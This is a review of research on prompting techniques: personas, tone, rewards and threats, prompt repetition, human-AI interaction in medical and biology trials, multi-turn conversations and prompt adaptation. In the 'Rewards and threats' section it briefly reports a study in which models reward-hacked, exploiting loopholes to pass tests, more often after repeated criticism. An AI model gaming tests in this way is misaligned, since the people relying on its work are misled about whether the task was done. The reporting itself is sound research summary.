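Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested expert roles on six models. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest role description and to 66.3% with the longest. On open-ended requests that another model marked out of ten, roles helped in five of eight categories. Roles raised the score by 0.65 points for extracting information from a text but lowered it by 0.65 for coding. In one case, a model correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35/36 without a role, but miscounted the outcomes when given a mathematician's role.

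Other results are more favourable. *Principled Personas* (2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks and found that expert roles usually helped or made no significant difference, but irrelevant details about the expert could lower scores by almost 30 points. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026), role phrases improved reasoning scores, and replacing "expert" with "amateur" lowered them. The size of the effect varied with the model, the benchmark and the phrase's position in the prompt.

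People seldom assign a model a role to help it answer multiple-choice questions. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) used tasks from real conversations in which users had assigned a role, such as writing a short guideline on heart failure as a cardiologist. They ran each task with and without the role on eight models and had an AI judge score both answers against the same checklist. Roles raised the score for expert depth by 8 points for GPT-5.4 and by 18 to 20 points for four Qwen models, but had no effect on the score for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

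The researchers had also added rules that a program could check, such as "no commas" or a required opening. Compliance fell by 17 to 30 points in all eight models when the prompt included a role. This is a serious problem for anyone who feeds the answers into other software. Ji and colleagues also warn that roles lead models to make up specifics such as references, but the evidence for this is weaker. Scores for avoiding unsupported specifics changed by less than 2.5 points in every model, and rose slightly in two.

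### Politeness and rudeness

The Wharton School's Generative AI Labs publish a series of short Prompting Science Reports that test popular advice with many repeated runs. For the first, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, put the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They ran every question 100 times with each prompt, or 19,800 runs per prompt and model. They then had to decide how many of the 100 answers must be right for a question to count as passed. With the benchmark's usual prompt, the approximate scores were:

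| A question counts if the model is right in | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 runs | 30% | 30% |
| At least 90 runs | 36% | 33% |
| At least 51 runs | 47% | 39% |

The strictest standard suits work where no error is acceptable, and the loosest suits someone who asks several times and takes the majority answer. GPT-4o looks clearly better than the smaller model only under the loosest standard, and even there the gap was not statistically significant. Meincke and colleagues point out that under the strictest standard neither model significantly beat the 25% expected from guessing. That comparison is too harsh, because a guessing model would score 25% under this standard only if it picked the same letter every time. If it guessed afresh each time, it would almost never be right 100 times in a row.

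They also compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 61 percentage points between the two on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Differences that large over 100 runs are very unlikely to be chance, but they nearly cancelled out when averaged over all the questions. Only one of the 18 comparisons between the polite, commanding and plain versions was statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce. Politeness can therefore affect accuracy on a particular question, but a user can't know in advance which questions it will help.

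A better-known experiment, *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025), tested GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions written with ChatGPT's help. Each question came in five tones, from very polite to very rude ("You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?"). Over ten runs, GPT-4o averaged 80.8% with the very polite versions and 84.8% with the very rude ones. The difference was statistically significant but amounts to two questions out of 50. The significance test compared repeated runs of the same questions, so it doesn't establish whether the effect would hold for other questions.

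The effect did not hold up when Dobariya and Kumar repeated the test on the same questions in February 2026. In their follow-up paper, also titled *Mind Your Tone* (2026), GPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite prompts and 82.6% with very rude ones. They also tested four models on 570 MMLU questions in seven tones, with flattery and threats added. The gap between the best and worst tone was about 1 to 2 points for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 11 to 12 points for the smaller GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. No tone was best for all four models.

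Quiroz-Gutierrez's November 2026 *Fortune* article, *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, reported that tone could also change computing costs by as much as 44.3%. The figure comes from a third experiment, in Kumar and Dobariya's *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), which gave the same four models the 570 questions with new prefixes and counted the tokens in the replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite averaged 2,195 tokens with the polite prefix and 1,222 with the neutral one, which is 44.3% fewer. For each of the other three models, the shortest average was 13% to 23% below the longest.

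Tone may not be the cause, though, because the prefixes also gave different instructions. The neutral one asked for "the single letter" of the correct option, the rude one told the model not to give any extra text, and the polite one asked it to evaluate the question carefully. A polite request for a brief answer might have saved just as many tokens. Kumar told *Fortune* that rude and threatening language produces shorter answers, but Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote its longest answers in response to threats.

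In this third experiment, accuracy varied by at most three points across the tones, even for the two models that had varied by 11 or 12 earlier. This time, the models received a separate instruction to show their reasoning step by step. With neutral prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 88.3%, up from 70.9%. The new prefixes may have contributed to the increase, but the request for reasoning probably improved accuracy far more than any tone did.

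### Rewards and threats

People have offered to tip models since at least 2023, when a social media post recommended it. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested offers from $1 to $1,000 on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Such offers might help because models learn from human writing, in which a promised reward may go with more careful work. There is still little evidence that they do help. Do and colleagues found at most two supporting papers for any kind of task.

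For threats, the two larger tone experiments provide a direct check, because they used the same models and the same 570 questions. The figures show how far accuracy with a threat was above or below accuracy with a neutral prompt, in percentage points:

| Model | "I will destroy you" and similar | "Your environment will be wiped" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.1 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | −11.1 | +0.5 |
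| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.3 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −6.7 | −1.2 |

The effect changed direction for three of the four models. The second experiment also told models to show their reasoning and used a different neutral prompt, so the wording of the threat may not explain the change. Either way, these results can't predict the effect of a new threat.

Pressure can also encourage cheating. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to pass a test instead of doing the task. Among the three models that cheated (GPT-5.6, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model), repeated failure and criticism raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while a threat to shut the model down left it nearly unchanged at 67%. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating, but it gives users a reason to check how a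 coding agent got the tests to pass after they repeatedly scolded it.

Since November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy has also prohibited sustained cruelty towards its models.

### Repeating the prompt

Most language models process text from left to right, so the numbers they compute for an early word cannot depend on later words. If the answer options come before the question, the model processes them without any information from the question. Including the whole prompt twice solves this, because the model can use all of the first copy when it processes the second.

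In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested repeating the prompt on seven popular models in February and March 2025, with reasoning off. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 tests and never fell significantly. The largest gains came on artificial tasks, such as naming the 25th person in a list of 50, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the extra length alone did not cause the gains.

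When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, repetition helped in 5 of 28 tests, hurt in one and made no significant difference in the rest. Models often restate the question when they start reasoning, so they already have a second copy. Repetition is therefore most useful when someone has switched reasoning off to save time or money. Even then, it can lower a small model's scores on some benchmarks. In *PARTREP* (2026), it raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by over 1.6 points but lowered its scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro.

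Repeating only the instructions can instead make models follow them more often without improving accuracy. *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (Lavrenko, 2026) tested seven open models on 300 medical questions, with instructions to work through eight headed sections, including the facts, the best alternative answer and a reconsideration. A second copy of the instructions raised the share of replies that passed all the checks on these sections from 90.2% to 93.2%. Accuracy was 60.21% with either one copy or two, and 60.9% with no such instructions, so the procedure made the answers easier to inspect but no more accurate.

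### Extra instructions and their price

Detail can help when it tells the model something it doesn't know, such as who will read a text or what format the answer should take. In the Wharton experiment, removing the line that specified the answer's format lowered the share of questions GPT-4o got right in all 100 runs by about nine percentage points. The share it got right in most runs barely changed, so the line improved the model's consistency rather than its knowledge.

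Telling a model how hard to work is a different kind of detail. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, measured its cost on 24 programming tasks with large open models and Claude Sonnet 5. The authors work at a company, PointFive, but fixed their hypotheses and measures in advance. They found these effects on the open models:

| Instruction added to the prompt | Reasoning tokens, compared with the plain prompt |
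|---|---|
| Develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best | 2.4 to 7.4 times as many |
| Think deeply | 1.6 to 2.2 times as many |
| Be especially certain | 1.3 to 1.9 times as many |

Restating the whole task word for word added almost no work, so the extra work came from what the instructions asked for rather than their length. Asking for several approaches did not improve the success rate, which was 95.2%, compared with 96.5% for the plain prompt. Agents typically worked out about three extra strategies and discarded them. Success rates this high left little room for improvement, and few tasks involved choices about a program's overall design, where comparing approaches might help.

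The software around the model affected cost even more than the prompt's wording did. Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per successful task as PI.DEV, a simpler agent program with a similar success rate.

Prompting techniques also take the person's time. Adding "please" or a second copy of the prompt takes seconds, while writing good examples may take several minutes. Suppose the office worker from the earlier example, who had to redo 10% of the model's email summaries by hand, spends five minutes writing examples that halve this share. That saves an average of 3 seconds per email, so the worker makes up the five minutes after 100 emails. The examples only have to be written once, but longer answers add reading time to every email. Software that rewrites prompts could save some of the writing time, but not the reading time.

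Asking agents to do less work can make them miss requirements. Weinberger and Hozez tested a prompt that told agents to make the smallest sufficient change and then stop. It did no measurable harm on clearly specified tasks. But on a task with an ambiguous description, three of five runs failed the hidden tests, compared with none of five for the plain prompt. The agents that failed had stopped before reading the file that listed the requirements.

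## What happens when ordinary people write the prompts?

People who ask a model about a rash or a maths problem rarely write the complete question that a benchmark contains. They leave out details, ask about something slightly different, or add information only after a bad reply. In studies where ordinary people wrote the prompts, accuracy was often much lower than when the same models were tested alone. In one large medical trial, people who used a model did no better than people who didn't.

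Studies of this kind compare the model alone on a prepared prompt, the person alone, and the person using the model. The last of these can't be calculated from the other two. Let r be the chance that the model gives the right answer at some point in the conversation, k the chance that the user then keeps it, and s the chance that the user ends up right when the model never gives it. Then:

chance of a right final answer = r × k + (1 − r) × s

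A benchmark measures accuracy with the evaluator's prompts, whereas r depends on the user's prompts. Testing the person alone measures their accuracy over all questions, but s covers only the questions where the model failed and may have misled them. Neither test measures k.

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly from prepared prompts, and a person working alone answers 50% correctly. If the person copies out every question in full and accepts every reply, they also score 90%. Now suppose the person writes their own prompts, and the model's replies are correct only 60% of the time. If the person's final answer is right 70% of the time when the model is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong, they score 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 50%, the same as without the model.

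### Early studies

In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), Lee, Srivastava and colleagues tested people alone, models alone, and people using models. They gave multiple-choice questions from MMLU to 342 crowd workers, who answered half alone and half with one of four models, which they could ask whatever they liked. Workers using the best model, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, got 69% right, while those using the other models got 48% to 54%. People with a model generally did better than either the people or the model alone. The main exception was US foreign policy, where two of the models were more accurate by themselves.

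The models' ranking also changed when people used them. On nutrition questions, one small model was the least accurate by itself but tied for first place as an assistant. The study had only 30 questions, six per subject, so these reversals might not appear with other questions. In a separate experiment, 350 workers solved crosswords with the same four models. On one of the five puzzles, people using the instruction-trained GPT-3 found it more helpful than the other groups found their models, but their solutions were less accurate.

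*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, studied how people without AI training write prompts. Ten participants tried to improve a chatbot that guides a cook through a recipe. They tended to try a change, look at one conversation and draw a general conclusion from it. They also preferred to give instructions, as they would to a person, and seldom wrote example replies for the chatbot to imitate. A sample of ten can reveal such habits but is too small to show how common they are.

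### The Oxford medical trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios and imagined being the patient. The underlying conditions ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

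The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
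|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's replies to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Accuracy fell twice, first when participants described the scenario and again when they used the replies. In the formula, r for GPT-4o was about 66% instead of 95%. k was at most 53% (34.5/65.7), a value it would reach only if every right answer came from the conversation. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants who used models.

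To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

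Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. On average, the models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so their lists were only slightly more accurate than the models' suggestions.

The gap between roughly 95% and 34% probably exaggerates how much accuracy was lost, though. An answer counted as correct if it contained at least one relevant condition, with no penalty for wrong ones, so the models working alone had more chances to score if they gave longer lists than the participants did. The choice of care level avoids this problem because it allowed only one answer, and the gap there was smaller. The models alone were right 56.3% of the time on average, while no group using a model exceeded 44.2%. The control group did about as well as the groups using a model.

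Models have a fairly small advantage over laypeople in making this kind of choice, which limits how much they can help. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review of earlier studies, found average accuracies of 58% to 70% for language models and 47% to 62% for laypeople.

A less generally capable tool can help people more if it gets the necessary information out of them. In the trial reported in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, people judged how urgently a case needed care, then judged it again after using either ChatGPT or Ada, an app that asks the user a series of questions about symptoms. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but stayed almost the same with ChatGPT (54.8% before and 54.2% after). Most of the difference came from cases that people could safely treat at home. Ada raised accuracy on these from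 13.1% to 36.9%, while ChatGPT lowered it from 16.3% to 8.1%. ChatGPT's users may have become more cautious without getting better at telling urgent cases from less urgent ones.

### Turning benchmark questions into conversations

The medical trials do not show whether people would do better with an ordinary test question, which already contains everything the model needs. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested this with 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgment. In the main study, 650 online workers each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They earned a ten-cent bonus for each right answer. Half of them had to try each chatbot question on their own before using the chatbot.

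Standard benchmark prompting predicted the workers' accuracy poorly. When the models were given five solved examples and asked for a single letter, their scores differed from those of the workers using them by 21 percentage points on average. When the models were given only the question and its options and could answer freely, the difference was 10 points. This second method is closer to what a user does, but it still overestimated the workers' accuracy with GPT-4o in four of the five subjects.

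The gap between the two models also shrank when people used them. GPT-4o led by 25 points when the models answered freely by themselves, but by nine when people went directly to the chatbot and five when they tried the question first. A company that considered these results as well as the benchmark might decide that the larger model is not worth the extra cost.

Chang and colleagues also tried to predict accuracy on each question from the model's score and the person's score together. The predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.55 for people who had tried the question first and 0.63 for those who had not, so they accounted for about 30% to 40% of the variation between questions. Sampling noise explains some of the remaining variation, but not most of it. If people had obtained the model's own accuracy on each question, the model's scores and theirs should have correlated at 0.88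 or more, but the actual correlation was about 0.45.

One reason is that only 34% of the conversations followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which the user enters more or less the original question, the model answers, and the user submits that answer. In more than 300 conversations, people ended up wrong on questions that GPT-4o alone had answered correctly 50 times out of 50. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, a wrong answer in 21%, and no clear answer in 43%. In 69% of them, the user's first real prompt was not a close copy of the question. Many users asked something related but ambiguous, for example by leaving out a number that a maths problem needed. Some volunteers in the GPT-3 experiment had also left out essential facts.

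So most of these failures came from r, not k. In the Oxford trial, both r and k were low. The difference may be partly because a maths answer is easier to recognise and adopt than one diagnosis among several, but the studies also differed in many other ways.

People sometimes improved on the model as well. Some conversations ended with the right answer even on questions that GPT-4o alone got right less than 10% of the time. In 49% of those conversations, GPT-4o supplied the answer, so the user's prompts had drawn out an answer that the benchmark's prompts rarely did. Compared with the model alone, people using GPT-4o did worse on 57% of questions and better on 15%. People using Llama did worse than the model alone on 39% and better on 44%, partly because Llama made more mistakes that people could catch.

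Workers who tried a question before consulting the chatbot benefited from using it, though they still did worse than the model could by itself. After consulting it, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

### Instructions spread over several turns

In a conversation, people often supply information bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) measured how much this lowers model performance by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. One is a maths problem that asks how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. The answer is five hours, because he gains 12 an hour. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and the melting comes up last. A model that answers before the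 melting is mentioned will probably say three hours.

In one experiment, each instruction was split into pieces, and GPT-4o mini played the user, revealing at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39% lower than with the complete instruction. GPT-4.1 dropped from 96.6% to 72.6% on writing code and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. Scores fell even though the split version let models make several attempts on most tasks, with the conversation ending as soon as one was correct.

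The researchers ran each instruction ten times to see whether the models had lost ability or consistency. Scores in the better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between these and the worse runs (the 10th percentile) more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could still do most of the tasks, but less reliably. Setting the temperature to zero for both GPT-4o and the simulated user still left a gap of about 30 points.

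Models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early, and then build on it after new information had made it wrong. The researchers tested two ways of reminding the models what the user had said, on four of the tasks:

| How the information arrived | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One complete instruction | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All the pieces as a list in one prompt | 84.4% | 90.9% |
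| One piece per turn | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece per turn, repeating the earlier ones each time | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| One piece per turn, then all of them again at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |

Models scored almost as well with the list as with the original instruction, so rewording the instruction into pieces did little harm. But GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it got the list in a fresh prompt and only 76.6% when a conversation ended by repeating the same pieces, so the earlier turns themselves lowered its score. Someone whose conversation has gone wrong will therefore probably do better starting a new one, with everything in the first message, than correcting the old one.

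Laban and Hayashi think models may do even worse in real conversations, because their simulated user always revealed everything the model needed. But the simulated user never pointed out a mistake, as some of the Oxford participants did. Real people also seldom give facts one at a time, though in a smaller test on two models, splitting an instruction into just two pieces was enough to make both unreliable.

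These results are good evidence about models but weaker evidence about people. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in their ten scenarios, and the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants did. The simulated patients also struggled with different scenarios than people did. Chang and colleagues' simulated users were also too successful until the researchers trained them on real conversations.

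Newer models still lose accuracy over several turns, though not all do. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, with users who revised their request or switched to another one, and found drops of up to about 30% relative to a single prompt. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' series of questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and its lead over GPT-4o fell from 17.0 points to 8.8. This test did not compare the same question asked in one turn and over several, so the scores may have fallen because follow-up questions are harder. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) did make that comparison, for models connected to a document search. Most lost accuracy, but at least one kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.

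Training can also close much of the gap. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small open models to answer a request split across several turns as they would answer the complete one. Afterwards, the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance.

### Novices and biology

Many models now do well on written biology tests, but to assess the risk of misuse, a developer or government also needs to know how much the models would help someone without training. Researchers call this uplift, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as the change in people's capability or performance that results from access to AI.

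*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on a set of biology tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant.

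The trial could have missed a real effect, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A large gain is therefore unlikely for these models and users, but a moderate one is quite possible.

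All participants had received four hours of training in using language models, including how to prompt them. On the one task with enough successes to analyse, people who used the models more were no more successful. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that participants may not have been skilled enough to get the best help from the models, or that written tests may fail to measure what laboratory work requires. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, and the models also made mistakes.

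A study of computer-based tasks came closer to separating them, because the models could also attempt the tasks alone. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with models were "4.16× more accurate" than those with only the internet, but this figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with models, or roughly three and a half times as high.

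Yet the novices often did worse than the models they were using. The table shows four of the benchmarks, with scores for human experts where available. The experts could use the internet but not AI.

| Benchmark | Novices with models | Models alone | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% | 32.5% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | 31.0% |
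| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | – |

On the first two benchmarks, a novice who pasted in the question and accepted the best model's answer would have scored much higher. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score better. But most people tried to check the answers, which can lower accuracy when the person can't judge the biology, and about half were unsure what to do when models disagreed.

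The last row shows the opposite, though it may overstate how well the novices did. A few participants found that questions from Humanity's Last Exam were available online, so the researchers stopped using it early. Participants also had web search, several models and plenty of time, whereas the models working alone answered a single prompt. Only ten people worked on the benchmarks in the table, so individual habits could have affected the scores a lot.

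Risk assessment requires both benchmarks and trials with novices. The laboratory trial suggests that a high benchmark score can overstate how much a typical novice gains, while the computer-based study suggests that a trial with novices can understate how much someone better at using models would gain. The gain also depends on the model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an earlier trial in which Claude Opus 4 multiplied people's performance by 2.53 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 multiplied it by 1.70.

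### Would trained users do better?

Most of the people in these studies had no special knowledge of the subject. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

A trial with medical students fits this idea. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with a model named the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. The students with a model did much better than participants in the Oxford trial, but the two trials used different cases and scoring, and this one had no laypeople for comparison, so the students' training may not explain the difference.

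There is less evidence that a short course in prompting would be enough. Four hours of training produced no clear benefit in Hong and colleagues' study, but everyone who used the models had the training, so its own effect is unknown. In the experiment with consultants described earlier, those who had GPT-4 and an overview of prompting were right less often than those who had GPT-4 alone. Knowing what to tell the model and recognizing when its answer is wrong seem to depend more on knowing the subject than on training in prompting.

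### Would newer models do better?

The Oxford researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and the biology trials used models from 2025. Today's models are far more accurate when given a complete question. Bean and colleagues point out that the improvement could raise people's scores or only widen the gap between the model alone and the person using it. Much depends on whether a model identifies missing information and requests it.

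Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested this in July 2026 with newer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Doctors wrote four cases that open with a vague or harmless-sounding message, such as "leg sore maybe pulled it", and turn out to be potentially serious. The three models and four cases gave 12 conversations. In eight of them, the model's first reply included at least three questions relevant to how urgent the case was. But in nine, the first reply gave advice on home treatment before the patient had answered anything, and someone who felt ill might stop reading there.

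The models did better when the first message sounded alarming. All three responded to "chest hurt" with warning signs and questions. For the sore leg, which could have been a blood clot, all three began with advice for a strained muscle.

Models with similar accuracy can also differ in how they handle ambiguous cases. In *PSEBench* (2026), a test of how models sort reports of patient safety incidents, GPT-5 reached the right verdict 97.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 97.8%. Ambiguous cases should have been escalated, but GPT-5 escalated only 12.8% of them, while GPT-5.5 escalated 79.7%. A score based on complete, clear-cut cases would have shown almost none of this improvement.

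Developers can change some of this behaviour with a system instruction that users never see. When the medical researchers told the three models to ask the most important questions before advising, none of the 12 first replies contained premature advice. The instruction did less to make the models ask the right question. One patient, who was vomiting and blamed food poisoning, had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can be life-threatening. Only one of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply with the instruction, and none did without it. The researchers ran each conversation only once, so these counts are rough.

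## Do people adapt their prompts, and can software do it for them?

People change their prompts as they learn how a model behaves. In the largest experiment on this, these changes accounted for about half of the gain from a better image generator when people copied a picture, but only about 7% when they designed a logo. Software can do part of this work. It has helped people who start with a vague request, but it has made prompts worse for people who knew exactly what they wanted.

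### Old prompts on a new model

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compared two OpenAI image generators, DALL-E 2 and its successor, DALL-E 3. Two online experiments together produced usable data from 3,750 participants and nearly 37,000 prompts.

In the first experiment, run in December 2023, each participant tried to reproduce one of 15 pictures. In the second, run in mid-2025, each participant designed a logo from a short brief, such as one for a family-owned brewery in Vermont that required a pine tree, hops and barley. The researchers randomly gave each participant DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote every prompt first. Participants had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, and the best fifth earned an $8 bonus on top of their $4 fee. The generators did not use earlier prompts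 as context, so each prompt had to be complete.

For the copies, a program measured how similar each image was to the target, averaging over ten images per prompt to reduce the effect of luck. Logos have no target, so a language model compared them in pairs and chose the one in each pair that better met the brief. A statistical model then turned the results of nearly 21 million comparisons into scores.

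People with DALL-E 3 got better results in both experiments. They also wrote prompts about 24% longer and more often refined their previous prompt instead of starting over. The extra words were probably not filler, because the share of nouns and adjectives stayed the same.

To separate the contribution of the model from that of the prompts, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3. These people had written their prompts without seeing what the newer model could do, so any improvement came from the model:

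model effect = old prompts on new model − old prompts on old model

prompting effect = new prompts on new model − old prompts on new model

| | Copying a picture | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain from DALL-E 3 | 0.0164 | 0.8075 |
| Model effect | 0.0084 (51%) | 0.748 (93%) |
| Prompting effect | 0.0079 (48%) | 0.058 (7%) |
| Total gain in standard deviations | 0.19 | 0.57 |

Anyone who used prompts written for DALL-E 2 to test DALL-E 3 on copying would have missed about half of the improvement. That share is uncertain, because the reported p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% interval for the prompting effect of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, or 6% to 90% of the total gain. For logos, the prompting effect was not statistically significant.

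Jahani and colleagues attribute the contrast to the kind of task. A precise description helps someone who has to match a fixed target, whereas many different logos can satisfy the same brief. But the percentages make the contrast look larger than it was. For the copies, adaptation added about 0.09 standard deviations and the model about 0.10. For the logos, adaptation added about 0.04 and the model about 0.53. Adaptation's share was small for logos mainly because DALL-E 3 was so much better at them. Even if adaptation had added 0.09 to the logos, its share would have been only about 15%. The two tasks were scored on different scales, so the standard deviations are only roughly comparable, as are the percentages.

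The participants also differed in experience. About 31% of those in the first experiment had never used GPT, compared with 10% in the second, 18 months later. By 2025, people using DALL-E 2 may already have been writing the detailed prompts that suit newer models, which would shrink the measured prompting effect. The logo scores also depend on an AI judge that the researchers could not properly check. They had people compare about 19,000 pairs of images, but the raters often disagreed too much to provide a firm standard.

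### A formula for skill and effort

Jahani and colleagues describe the quality of a result, Q, with a simple formula:

Q = 1 − exp(−θsx)

Here θ is the model's capacity to turn prompts into good results, s is the user's skill at prompting, and x is the effort the user puts in. Quality is 0 without any effort and approaches 1, a perfect result, as effort grows. Each further unit of effort adds less quality than the one before but costs the same amount, k. The user therefore stops when another unit would add less than k, which happens at

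x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

and gives a quality of 1 − k/(θs). This requires θs to be greater than k, since otherwise no effort is worth its cost.

Suppose k is 0.15 and a new model doubles θs from 0.2 to 0.4. With the old model, the user chooses an effort of 1.44 and gets a quality of 0.25. The same effort with the new model gives a quality of 0.4375. But effort now achieves more, so the user raises it to 2.45 and reaches 0.625. Half of the total gain of 0.375 is the model effect (0.4375 − 0.25), and half is the prompting effect (0.625 − 0.4375).

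This resembles the result for copying pictures, but only because the numbers in the example suit it. The experiments did not estimate k, and a different value can reverse the conclusion:

| | k = 0.15 | k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort with the old model | 1.44 | 14.98 |
| Effort with the new model | 2.45 | 9.22 |
| Quality, old model and old effort | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Quality, new model and old effort | 0.4375 | 0.9975 |
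| Quality, new model and new effort | 0.625 | 0.975 |
| Model effect | +0.1875 | +0.0475 |
| Prompting effect | +0.1875 | −0.0225 |

When prompting is easy, the user has already come close to a perfect result with the old model. The new model gets there with less work, so the user gives up a little quality to save effort.

### Does a better model call for more effort?

In the 2025 preprint, Jahani and colleagues wrote that the best level of effort "also rises" as models improve. In their formula, it rises only while θs is less than e × k, or about 2.7k. Beyond that point, further improvements lower it. When k is 0.15, the turning point is θs = 0.408, and the first example ends just below it.

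At the turning point, quality is 1 − 1/e, or about 63% of perfect, so the formula predicts that people will work harder with a better model only if their results with the old one were fairly poor. Jahani and colleagues also assume that k is close to zero, which puts nearly everyone past the turning point. The formula then mostly predicts less effort and a negative prompting effect, the opposite of what they found for copying.

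The journal version of *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2026) makes the more cautious claim that the best level of effort "may change", but it still assumes that k is close to zero.

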